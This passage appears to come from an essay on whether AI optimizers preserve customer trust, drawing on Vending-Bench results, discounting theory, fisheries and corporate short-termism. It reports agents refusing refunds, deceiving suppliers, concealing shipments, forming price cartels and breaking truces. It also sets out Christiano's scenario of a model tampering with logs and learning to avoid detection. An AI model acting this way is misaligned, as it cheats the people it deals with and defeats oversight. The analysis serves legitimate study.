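The refunds are the closest evidence here about customer trust. The business magazine Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then changed its mind. When Andon Labs compared Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5, each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer, Opus 4.7 refunded none, and GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena.

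Opus 5 repeated the pattern. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model paid 8.54 dollars in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid 655 dollars and still won. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about 109 dollars a run, which is small compared with the 9,619 dollars that Andon Labs gives as the model's average balance in the solo version. GPT-5.6 Sol could easily have won for other reasons, so the result is not evidence that refunds increase profit.

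The results also don't show that honesty reduces earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 dropped nearly all the earlier misconduct and earned much less than Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, accepted supplier prices about twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty. These problems alone would have made it earn less.

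In the latest round, all three models deceived suppliers. Andon Labs reports that Grok 4.7 had written down its concealment of duplicate shipments as a policy. A real supplier can demand advance payment from a customer who has kept unpaid goods, or refuse to deal with that customer again. In the 2025 version, a language model wrote each supplier's replies, using real information about the company and the agent's requests. Backlund and Petersson don't list the agent's past conduct as an influence on those replies.

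In the Arena, the other party does remember past dealings. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, says that Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut its prices. However, broken truces are an odd test of whether an agent looks after what people value, because many of these agreements were meant to keep prices high and customers were better off when somebody broke them. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an earlier cartel, organized by Opus 4.6, which raised the price of bottled water to $3.

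### Whether the simulated customers come back

Whether this is strong evidence that capable agents neglect trust depends on what happens to sales after an agent ignores a customer.

In the 2025 sales formula that Backlund and Petersson describe, a language model sets each product's reference price, its usual sales at that price, and how strongly its sales respond to price changes. The simulation then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine, adds random noise, and limits sales to the stock available. None of the steps they describe accounts for how the agent has treated earlier customers.

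That version had no refund requests, so the model had few ways to mistreat customers. Andon Labs added them later, and Epoch AI lists them among the new complications but mentions no effect on later sales. In one run, according to TechRepublic, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text it processes) and that there was no clear penalty.

If version 2 kept this part of the old formula, L = 0, as it was for the neighbours of the café's noisy fan. An agent with perfect foresight and no discounting would then pay no refunds, because a refund lowers the final balance and earns nothing later. Opus 5's 8.54 dollars in refunds would be close to optimal. The benchmark could still show that an agent doesn't care about customers for their own sake, but not that a farsighted agent neglects profitable trust, because trust wouldn't be profitable in this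 simulation.

A small change to the simulation would make the test informative. Suppose a customer who receives a 3.50-dollar refund goes on buying a drink every two weeks, at a profit of 1 dollar each, and a customer who receives nothing never returns. A refund early in the year would bring in about 26 dollars of profit. A farsighted agent that cared only about the balance would pay refunds until fewer than eight weeks remained and then stop. A shortsighted agent would never pay, and an agent that cared about the customers would pay until the last day. Andon Labs could tell the three apart by whether the agent paid refunds and when it stopped.

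The date of the last refund matters because the simulated year has a known end, which gives agents a reason to use everything up before then. The scoring in version 2 strengthens that reason because it counts only money, so goods left unsold on the last day are worth nothing. The 2025 version counted them at their wholesale price. Agents seem to plan for the end of the year. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 kept several overlapping strategy notes, including two named "endgame_plan" with different capitalization.

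The wording of the task matters too. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post on a fan site, the prompt tells the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its balance after one year. Some agents may have read this as permission to lie, as in a bluffing game. In the Arena, agents could also report one another to a simulated management. But TechRepublic notes that every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing followed. An agent that had worked this out had no reason to expect punishment through that channel.

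Several models also showed signs of knowing that the people they dealt with were simulated. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model's reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". But the same model called price-fixing wrong "even in a simulation" and later in that run considered it under the name of market stabilization, so knowing that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain its behavior. According to TechFeed's summary, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs has also argued that the simulation is a weak excuse because, while people can tell a video game from real life, nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business.

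The models' reasons for behaving well are as informative as their misconduct. Opus 4.8 once declined to fix prices because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs concluded that its refusals came from fear of consequences, not ethics. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned down collusion, saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. In the café's terms, Opus 4.8 was guessing at p and L and could be expected to collude whenever its guess was low. Sonnet 4.5's reason didn't depend on either number.

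Real shops avoid some of these problems because their customers can stop buying. Anthropic has had Claude run a small shop in its office, partly as a follow-up to the simulation. But an agent can fail in a real shop for reasons unrelated to patience or trust. Futurism reports that in a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, the agent spent its money on a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

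### Making ratings cost something

*TruthMarketTwin* (2026), another simulated market with AI agents, has a similar gap. Buyers can rate sellers, but the ratings don't affect later sales or prices. Deception is therefore the *dominant strategy*, the choice that earns a seller most whatever the others do. Sellers that lie in this market are following its incentives, so their lies don't show whether they would also lie in a market like eBay, where a first bad rating hurt sellers badly.

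A *warrant* changes the incentive without needing repeat business. In its simplest form, a seller puts up a sum W behind a claim and forfeits it if the claim proves false. If buyers catch a false claim with probability p, and the seller pays at once, honesty pays when

G ≤ pW + γpL/(1 − γ).

With L = 0 the last term disappears, and so does γ. A seller that gains 50 from a lie and has a one in four chance of being caught stays honest if the warrant is at least 200, whether or not the seller is patient. The warrant therefore also works where foresight doesn't help, such as a sale to a tourist or the seller's last sale before closing. Somebody still has to establish that the claim was false. For claims that nobody can check, p is zero and no warrant is large enough.

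Someone who runs a marketplace for AI sellers can also penalize badly rated sellers, for instance by showing them to fewer buyers. The operator then has to choose how long the penalty lasts. If a seller gains 50 from cheating, has a one in four chance of being caught and loses 20 in each period of the penalty, a perfectly patient seller is indifferent between cheating and honesty when the penalty lasts ten periods. Deterring a seller with γ = 0.95 takes 15 periods, and below γ = 0.909 even a permanent penalty isn't enough. If each period is a day and the seller discounts by 10 percent a year, eleven days are enough. A brief penalty can therefore deter software that sells all day long, while the penalty would have to last years for a business whose customers come back once a year.

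Longer penalties are not always better. A seller whose rating can never recover has little left to lose by cheating. This is one possible explanation for why eBay sellers receive negative ratings faster after their first one. Letting old complaints expire gives the seller a reputation to protect again, but it also weakens the penalty for a first offence. Longer penalties also increase the harm that mistaken complaints do to honest sellers.

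The most serious weakness is a new account. A seller that can start again under another name, at a cost N, never loses more than N from a bad rating, just as an employer never loses more than the replacement cost from a worn-out cook. The condition for honesty becomes

G ≤ p × min(N, γL/(1 − γ)).

If a new identity costs 40, a seller with a one in four chance of being caught expects to lose at most 10, so it will cheat for a gain of 50 at any discount factor. In Shapiro's model, new sellers build their reputations by selling below cost at first, which raises the cost of a new identity. A marketplace could raise that cost more directly by requiring every new seller to post a deposit of at least 200, forfeited on the first proven fraud.

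## Discounting, and what sets an optimizer's horizon

The threat of losing a deposit can keep even an impatient seller honest, but most of the other protections depend on γ and on the date when scoring stops. Both numbers were made up for the café example. In a real AI system, they come from its training, its instructions and the finances of the people who run it.

### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

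When developers call an AI system "long-horizon", they usually mean that it can finish long tasks. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures this ability as a *task horizon*. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each agent that gives the chance of success at every task length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

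In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In January, METR (2026) had reported that it timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of evidence in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks, and models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

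Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for them than a 2-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps multiply it by ten. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests.

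The task horizon doesn't measure patience, whichever estimate of it is right. Choosing a supplier for the café might take a person an hour, but the consequences last for years. A system that can only do tasks of up to two hours could therefore make that choice for a goal that includes outcomes over the next thirty years.

A long horizon can mean either foresight (the ability to predict distant effects) or patience (the weight the goal gives to those effects). Preserving an attribute takes both. A manager that correctly predicts a yearly loss of 20 from the stale ingredients, but has γ = 0.5, buys them. A manager with γ = 0.95 that expects a loss of only 2 a year also buys them, because its threshold is 50/52, or about 0.96.

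More capable systems will probably have better foresight, which would correct the patient manager's mistake. But the impatient manager made no mistake, and forecasting next year's sales more accurately wouldn't change how much those sales count toward its goal.

### Where an AI system's impatience comes from

In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a system for what it does, and training pushes the system toward actions that earn a high total reward. Many versions multiply each later reward by a discount factor below 1 for every step of delay, partly to keep the total finite. With the same discount factor, a system is more patient if each step lasts longer.

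With γ = 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. If the café's manager makes one decision a day, a reward a year away counts for about 2.6 percent, and if it makes one an hour, for practically nothing. If the regulars' lost business is spread evenly over the year, the manager refuses the stale lot only when γ is at least 0.9989 per daily step, or 0.99995 per hourly step. A developer who makes an agent decide more often without raising γ therefore shortens its horizon in calendar time.

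Training is also divided into *episodes*, runs that begin in some state and stop at a set point. Language-model agents often receive their reward at the end of an episode, with no discounting within it, so the length of the episode matters more than γ. If every episode is one simulated week, losing regular customers months later doesn't reduce the system's reward, so training doesn't teach it to keep them. A simulation can compress a year into a few hours, but an agent learns to look after regular customers only if the simulated ones leave when the food gets worse, and Vending-Bench's customers may not do so.

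The episode length doesn't determine how far ahead the trained system's goal will extend. A system trained on one-week episodes could learn to maximize profit by the end of the week, or by the end of whatever period it faces. Both goals earn the same reward in training. If an owner then puts the system in charge for ten years, only the first goal would lead it to neglect regular customers from the start.

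The operator's instructions can then add a scoring date, such as the end of the simulated year in Vending-Bench. The chance of being replaced can shorten the horizon further. Suppose the manager has γ = 0.95, its goal covers only the profit made while it is in charge, and there is a 30 percent chance each year that the owner will switch to a newer system. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, which is too low for it to refuse the stale lot. The risk that a rival will take the regulars anyway has a similar effect. But if the manager's goal is the café's profit under any manager, the chance of replacement makes no difference.

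The operator's interest rate matters even if the AI system doesn't discount at all. Suppose the owner is in debt and tells the manager to make the owner's net worth in ten years as large as possible. The manager can use the 50 it saves on ingredients to repay some of the debt now, so it refuses the stale lot only if the interest rate on the debt is below about 38 percent. Few businesses pay that much. But if the regulars were worth 8 a year instead of 20, the limit would be about 10 percent, and a manager that doesn't discount would lose their trust if the café paid more than that on its loans.

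### Offering language models money now or later

Economists measure people's patience by offering them choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Somebody who finds 100 dollars today as good as 125 dollars in a year has a yearly γ of 0.8. Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh, in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (2024), gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 such choices in several languages. GPT-3.5 preferred the earlier reward whatever the amounts. GPT-4 weighed the delay against the amount, but its discount rates were considerably higher than people's. Both models were more patient in languages that mark the future tense weakly, such as German and Mandarin.

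In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to the choices of later models and found that *hyperbolic discounting* fit GPT-4o's choices much better than a constant γ. Under hyperbolic discounting, a payoff t years away has the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then slowly. People often discount this way too.

Hyperbolic discounting can make an optimizer postpone upkeep indefinitely. Suppose k = 0.5 and 100 dollars of upkeep in any year brings in 110 dollars a year later. Upkeep done now costs 100 dollars and has a discounted return of 110/1.5, about 73 dollars, so the optimizer skips it. Upkeep planned for ten years from now has a discounted cost of 100/6, about 16.7 dollars, and a discounted return of 110/6.5, about 16.9 dollars, so the optimizer schedules it. When the tenth year arrives, the optimizer faces the first calculation again and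 skips the upkeep.

Both studies tested models that are now old, using questions about money that the models would never receive. The differences between languages suggest that the models were partly reproducing how people write about waiting. An agent told to maximize a bank balance on 31 December also has a different goal from the one, if any, that shaped its answers to a questionnaire. A language model that gives impatient answers could still run a café patiently, or the reverse.

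### Learning about effects that take years

Even a patient optimizer has to learn how its choices affect the distant future. Google's ads group needed about three months of exposure to measure how users respond to extra ads, and many effects take much longer. Longer delays leave fewer completed examples to learn from, and the world has changed more since those examples began.

*The Surrogate Index* (Chetty, Athey and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for predicting long-term effects from short-term ones. Suppose a chain of cafés tries a cheaper supplier in some of its branches for six weeks. The supplier would save 10 dollars per regular over the next three years, and the chain wants to know how much profit per regular it would lose over the same period.

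1. From old records that cover several years, the chain works out how well early signs, such as visits and complaints in a six-week period, predict a customer's later profit.
2. It applies this formula to every regular in the trial. The predicted three-year profit is that customer's *surrogate index*.
3. It compares the average index in the branches with the cheaper supplier and in the others.

If each missed visit in six weeks predicts 30 dollars less profit over three years, and the cheaper food leads regulars to miss half a visit each on average, the index falls by 15 dollars. That is more than the 10 dollars saved, so the chain keeps its old supplier.

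Chetty and colleagues tested the method on a job training experiment in California. They showed that within a year and a half, researchers could have used short-term employment rates to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, would have been 35 percent smaller.

The method assumes that the change affects the long-run outcome only through the early signs, and that the early signs still predict that outcome as they did before. Both assumptions can fail in the café. Regulars may keep coming out of habit for six weeks and leave a year later when a newspaper reports on the supplier, in which case the index shows no loss. Or visits in the old records may have dropped mostly because people took long holidays, so a missed visit predicted a much smaller long-run loss than it does after a bad meal.

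Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, consider it implausible in many settings that the early signs capture the whole effect. In their model, the change acts on something nobody observes, such as customers' satisfaction, and each early sign is a noisy measure of it. Noise makes the predicted long-run effect too small. With k equally noisy signs, the estimate shrinks to a fraction

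kσ_S² / (kσ_S² + σ_E²)

of the true effect, where σ_S² is the variance of satisfaction and σ_E² is the variance of the noise in each sign.

If the two variances are equal and the chain tracks only visits, its estimate is half the true effect. A real loss of 15 dollars then looks like 7.50, less than the saving of 10, and the chain switches to the cheaper supplier. If it tracks four such signs, the estimate is 12 dollars and the chain keeps its current supplier. Noise doesn't shrink the saving in the same way, because the saving appears directly in the accounts. So this error always favors neglect, by making both the loss from running down trust and the gain from building it look smaller than they are.

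Adding more signs helps only if their errors are independent and they cover what the change affects. Lal and colleagues show that the estimate shrinks most for whatever the signs measure worst. A chain could track fifty kinds of click and purchase and still badly underestimate a loss of customers' confidence in its hygiene. Lal and colleagues also found that regression methods that shrink the weights on all the signs did much better than picking the few signs most correlated with the long-run outcome.

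The old records come from a time when nobody was trying to raise the index, so they may not show what happens once it is used as a score. A manager who earns a bonus for raising it could hand out coupons that bring everyone back within six weeks but have no effect over the following three years.

### Managers who have to meet a forecast

Firms already delegate long-run goals and judge the results on short-run figures. Shareholders delegate to managers, and stock analysts publish profit forecasts for each firm. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) reports that about 90 percent of surveyed American managers felt pressure to meet short-term profit targets. Almost half said they would rather reject a profitable project than miss the analysts' forecast.

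Many managers seem to act to avoid narrowly missing profit forecasts. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2025), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism*, studied about 2,200 American public firms from 1990 to 2019. Profits matched the forecast or beat it by up to 0.05 percent of the firm's assets in about 6 percent of cases, and fell short by no more than that margin in fewer than 2 percent.

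Terry compared firms that just met their forecasts with firms that just missed. Growth in research spending was 4.4 percentage points lower at the firms that just met them, and growth in patents over the next four years was 23 points lower. Growth in spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly differ. Accounting rules explain why managers would cut research instead, because firms subtract research spending from profit at once but spread the cost of a machine over years. Executives also had an incentive to meet forecasts. Those who just met them earned 3.6 percent more than those who just missed, and were 2.8 points less likely to leave within a year, against an average of 12.3 percent.

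Errico and colleagues made the same comparison for customers. *Markups*, the gap between price and production cost, grew 1.36 percentage points faster at firms that just met their forecasts than at firms that just missed them. They also measured how managers viewed their customer base, using software that classifies sentences in investor calls as positive or negative. After two years, this measure had worsened by almost 10 percent at the firms that just met their forecasts, compared with those that just missed. This result is less certain because it comes from 1,770 observations, against nearly 15,000 for markups.

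Neither comparison shows causation. A firm in better condition can more easily absorb a last-minute cut, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and some of the gap in markups may come from creative accounting.

A bonus can produce this behavior in a patient manager. Suppose the café's manager receives 1 percent of all profits and has γ = 0.9, with all amounts in hundreds of dollars. The stale lot brings the manager 0.5 now and costs it 1.8 later, so it refuses. Now add a bonus of 2 for reaching this year's profit target, which the café would otherwise miss by 30. Buying the lot saves 50, enough to reach the target, so the manager gains 2.5 now, loses 1.8 later, and buys it. In a year when the café is far above or below its target, the manager still refuses, so somebody who tested it then would conclude that it was patient.

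### The case against corporate short-termism

Owners may have good reasons to impose this pressure. In Terry's model, managers enjoy running a larger firm and would otherwise spend more on research than is good for the owners. Profit targets restrain them and raise the value of the average firm by about 1 percent. But research also benefits people outside the firm, who lose out when firms do less of it. Terry estimates that the pressure slows economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers welfare by about 1 percent.

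Errico and colleagues get a different result for consumers. In their model, managers without targets charge too little because they like having many customers. Targets raise the average firm's markups by 0.2 percentage points and its profits by 1.2 percent. Prices rise, but the higher profits go to households, so consumption rises by 0.07 percent a year. The households in the model are identical, so every customer receives a share of the extra profit, whereas a real customer who owns no shares would only pay the higher price.

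A manager that prefers a full dining room might treat the café's regulars better than one that only maximizes profit. It would keep more of their trust than profit justifies, which might be closer to what people want.

Some scholars think managers generally favor the long term too much. Kastiel (2021), in *Long-Term Bias, Incentives, and Agency Costs*, discusses the work of Michal Barzuza and Eric Talley, who define *long-term bias* as a preference for a long-term investment over a better short-term one. Managers tend to overrate their control over projects they chose themselves, and a ten-year project gives them little feedback to correct the error. Investors then wait longer and earn less. Kastiel also cites the legal scholar Mark Roe, who argues that short-termism in the stock market is relatively unimportant.

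Kastiel doubts that long-term bias survives strong incentives. He argues that pay, falling share prices and the risk of dismissal make managers more realistic, and that only a minority of chief executives keep their stock options longer than they must, as overconfident ones would. He adds that outsiders can hardly distinguish managers who honestly overrate a distant project from those who are expanding the company for their own benefit.

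Evidence that long-term firms do better is inconclusive, since firms with good prospects can more easily afford to invest for the long term. The narrower finding that managers behave differently just above a target is more robust. It concerns how results are scored near one date and doesn't require markets as a whole to be shortsighted.

### Barak and Edelman against Christiano

AI systems might never need long-term goals. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that the distant future is so hard to predict that extra skill helps most on short, well-defined jobs. People who use short-term AI systems as tools could then compete with a system that pursues its own long-term goals. Barak described a company whose leaders aim at profit a decade away but give each software project a clear metric, such as page loading time, clicks or user satisfaction. The leaders would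 have to be patient enough to protect customers' trust, even if the AI system had only short-term goals. But they would also have to pick metrics that predict trust, a problem that the surrogate index only partly solves.

Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its advantage in short, well-defined decisions, and that deliberately narrow systems could postpone serious trouble. Some researchers would train systems to be short-sighted on purpose for this reason. He disagreed about where long-term goals come from. Barak and Edelman had in mind developers who want a system that plans far ahead. Christiano described how developers who want only short-term work could produce long-term goals anyway:

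1. A business trains a system to write code. Judging code on paper misses too much, so the business runs it and rewards the system for low server load and happy users in the first hour.
2. This also rewards code that only makes the measurements look good, for instance by altering logs or faking user reports. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40 percent chance that this becomes a significant problem with current training methods.
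3. Weeks later, the business notices that customers are not coming back. It labels the offending code as bad and trains the system on those examples.
4. The system stops. It may have learned not to tamper with the measurements, or it may have learned not to tamper in any way that the business would catch later.

If it learned the latter, its goal now extends as far ahead as the business checks. Selection alone could have the same result. Suppose 95 of 100 systems tamper whenever they can get away with it for an hour, and the other 5 have long-term goals and wait. Removing the systems that get caught leaves those 5.

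One objection is that businesses bear these costs themselves, so a firm that saw its AI system tamper with its measurements would look for a real solution, just as an employer takes precautions against a dishonest bookkeeper. Christiano accepted that tampering would probably cost the firm something, and that firms might well adopt an easy technical solution if one existed. But he expected that a firm could quickly remove any common problem by training on examples of it. This would remove the visible loss whether or not it removed the cause, and firms that settled for it would have an advantage over those that didn't.

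Developments since then partly support Barak and Edelman. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reinforcement learning has produced gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. But Andon Labs already gives agents a goal a year away, though only in a simulation. Christiano has become more alarmed. During the exchange, he put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent. By November 2026 he sat on OpenAI's board, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. Mother Jones calls the fear of an overthrow so soon an outlier, and Christiano doesn't mention in the quotation how far ahead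 AI systems plan.

If Christiano's mechanism works, it would give a shortsighted system some of the patience the argument for preservation needs. If a café owner retrained an AI manager each time regulars left, the manager would begin to count their leaving as a loss. But it would count only the damage the owner eventually notices and traces back to the food. In the stale-ingredients example, training would teach it pL instead of L, where p is the chance that the owner finds out.

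Christiano thought that researchers could probably measure whether training teaches a system not to tamper or only not to get caught. The owner could check the regulars' trust six months after every decision during training, then make surprise checks a year after some decisions. A manager that had learned to keep its customers' trust would do about as well at both checks, but one that had learned only to pass the six-month check would do worse at one year, because it would choose savings that damaged trust in the seventh month.

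## Competition and the pressure toward short horizons

So far, the café's manager has assumed it will keep its regulars' future business, and one owner has held all the fishing rights to the lake. Competitors can make a patient optimizer act like an impatient one in three ways. They may take the stock before the optimizer benefits from preserving it, put the optimizer out of business before it collects the return, or win the market first by neglecting the attribute the optimizer is preserving.

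### Rivals who can take the same fish

David Levhari and Leonard Mirman, in *The Great Fish War* (1980), calculated how much rival fleets leave in the water when each plans ahead. Suppose N boats share a lake that can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish. The next season's stock is 1,000 tonnes times the square root of the fraction of that capacity they leave, so 250 tonnes left become 500. Each boat has γ = 0.95 and values doubling its catch equally whether the catch is small or large.

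A boat that leaves a tonne in the lake gives up the whole tonne now, but next season every boat can catch the fish it adds. If each boat plans its best response to the others, together they leave a fraction

αγ / (N − (N − 1)αγ)

of the stock, where α is 0.5 because of the square root. A sole owner leaves αγ, or 47.5 percent. The table shows where the stock settles, and the discount factor at which a sole owner would leave the same number of fish.

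| Boats | Stock, tonnes | Total yearly catch, tonnes | Sole owner's γ with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 249 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 311 | 214 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 153 | 130 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 43 | 41 | 0.09 |

Two patient boats therefore treat the lake as one quite impatient owner would, and all of them catch less than they could. More patience would barely help. If all five boats gave the future full weight, they would leave 167 tonnes of fish in the lake instead of 153, compared with 500 for an equally patient sole owner.

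Under open access, the number of boats can also grow. In H. Scott Gordon's 1954 analysis, each new boat thins the stock and reduces the others' daily catch, and boats keep arriving until a day's fishing earns only what it costs. In the lake where catching a tonne costs its full sale price once the stock falls to 100 tonnes, the stock ends at 100. For the fast-growing species, the boats then land 72 tonnes a year and make no profit. A sole owner with a discount rate of 10 percent would hold the stock at 500 tonnes, land 200 a year and keep four fifths of the revenue as profit.

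Open access reduces the stock to 100 tonnes whatever the boats' discount rates, whereas a sole owner would fish it down that far only with an infinite discount rate. A boat that leaves a tonne in the water benefits next year only if no other boat catches it first. The chance of that is about one in five with five equal boats and one in a thousand with a thousand. As the number of boats grows, the tonne's shadow price to any single boat falls toward zero, though the tonne is still valuable to the boats as a group.

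A known closing date also does more damage among rivals than under a sole owner. Suppose five boats share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock doubles after each season, up to that limit. Each boat can take 10 tonnes a season forever. In the last season every boat takes all it can, so each gets 20. In the season before, if the others take 10 tonnes each, a boat that does the same can expect 30 over the two seasons, but a boat that takes everything the others leave gets 60 at once. Every boat therefore has a reason to empty the lake one season early. Once they all expect that, the same calculation applies to the season before, and so on back to the first. A perfectly patient sole owner would empty the lake only in the last season.

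### Closing before the return arrives

Competition can also end the optimizer's business. We therefore multiply γ by s, the café's yearly chance of survival, just as we multiplied it by the manager's chance of keeping its job when the owner might switch to a newer system. With γ = 0.95 and s = 0.7, the product is 0.665, again below the 0.714 threshold, so even a patient manager buys the stale ingredients. It would refuse only if the café had at least about a 75 percent chance of surviving each year.

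A firm's chance of survival may also depend on the choice it makes. Suppose a price war has left the café unable to pay its rent, and buying the stale lot would save 50 on ingredients, enough to cover the gap. If the manager refuses the lot, the café closes and loses its regulars anyway. A café without regulars is worth more than a closed one, so the manager buys the lot at any discount factor. A loan would solve the problem, since regulars who bring in 20 a year could soon repay 50, but a bank may not accept customers' goodwill as security for a loan to a failing café.

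In *Capital-Market Imperfections and Countercyclical Markups* (1996), Judith Chevalier and David Scharfstein found signs of this behaviour in American supermarkets. During recessions, chains with tighter finances tended to raise their prices relative to other chains. They argue that a low price is an investment in future market share, and a firm that is short of cash cuts that investment to earn more now.

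### A cheaper rival that wins first

In some markets, whoever gets ahead early keeps the customers. Suppose two canteens compete for a new office district, and whichever is cheaper in the first year wins all the business for good. If they charge the same, each has an even chance of winning. A canteen that cuts corners on food can charge less. The winner then earns 100 a year if it treated its customers well and 60 if it cut corners. At γ = 0.95, these future earnings are worth 1,900 and 1,140.

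| | Rival serves good food | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Serve good food | 950 | 0 |
| Cut corners | 1,140 | 570 |

Cutting corners pays more whatever the rival does, so both canteens do it and each expects 570 instead of 950. More patience wouldn't change this, because a different γ multiplies all four payoffs by the same factor. The canteens are competing for a future in this market, so the more they value that future, the more the early contest matters to them.

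The result depends on how much damage the neglect does. If a winner with a bad reputation earned less than 50 a year, a canteen would serve good food if it expected its rival to, but it would still cut corners if it expected the rival to do so. The two could agree on a minimum standard, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and several agents in the Vending-Bench Arena did break their truces. A food inspector who enforces the standard on both canteens removes the problem.

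In this model, one seller takes the whole market. If customers can easily switch back, the canteen that served good food has another chance to win them back.

### Secure tenure

If competition is what depletes the stock, giving each competitor a secure claim on it should make them more careful. A *catch share* entitles its holder to a fixed percentage of the total catch that a regulator allows each year, and the holder can usually sell it. Suppose five holders each own a fifth. If the regulator lowers the total by one tonne, each holder gives up a fifth of a tonne now and gets a fifth of that tonne and its growth later. Each holder's return is the same F′(x) as the sole owner's, so all five would want to keep the same stock as a sole owner.

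Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham tested the idea in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), using records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, 121 of which had adopted catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below a tenth of its highest recorded catch. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to be collapsed as the rest. Governments don't choose fisheries for catch shares at random, so the researchers also compared fisheries that had catch shares with similar ones that didn't, and followed the same fisheries over time. They estimated that if every fishery had adopted catch shares in 1970, about 9 percent would have been collapsed by 2003 instead of 27 percent.

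One weakness is that collapse is defined by a small catch. A small catch may mean that few fish are left, but it can also mean that a regulator has cut the quota to let the stock recover, or that the price has dropped. Timothy Essington (2010), in *Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries*, used direct measures for 15 programs, including the size of the fish population. On average, most of these measures did not improve under catch shares, though fishing crews threw away fewer of the fish they caught. Catches and fishing pressure clearly varied much less from year to year.

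It's also hard to separate the effect of a catch share from that of the enforced limit on total catch that comes with it, because a well-enforced limit can protect fish even if fishers are as impatient as before. The evidence therefore supports the combination of shares and enforced limits better than it supports the claim that ownership made fishers patient. And ownership can at most lead fishers to act as a sole owner would, which for a slow-growing species may mean catching every fish.

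Insecure ownership can speed up or slow down extraction, depending on the resource. Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon, in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (2000), compared countries by how likely owners were to lose their property because of politics. Countries with riskier ownership had less forest but pumped their oil more slowly. Cutting trees takes little equipment, while an oil well is a long-term investment that owners are less likely to make if they fear confiscation.

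The economist Mancur Olson applied the same reasoning to rulers in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything a village has, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. The villagers then have little reason to produce anything. A bandit strong enough to settle down and keep others out does better by taking only a regular share, so people still have a reason to work, and by paying for order and other public goods that raise the harvest. Olson's example is Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed heavily but fought roving bandits. His subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits.

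Suppose a village harvests 100 when the bandit takes nothing, and the harvest shrinks in proportion to the share the bandit takes. The bandit's income is highest when it takes half, which reduces the harvest to 50. If a dyke would add 10 a year to the harvest, the bandit would gain 5, so it builds the dyke only if it costs less than 5 a year. The village would want the dyke at any cost below 10. Secure tenure therefore leads to some care, but less than people want, as it did for the café. Olson added that a ruler who expects to fall soon has reason to seize property outright, so a stationary bandit with a low s acts like a roving one again.

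Olson supports his argument with historical illustrations, not a statistical test. In his account, the protection comes from having no rivals. Someone who owns every café in town can safely invest in customers' trust, but also faces less pressure to treat them well, because customers have nowhere else to go.

### Whether markets reward patience

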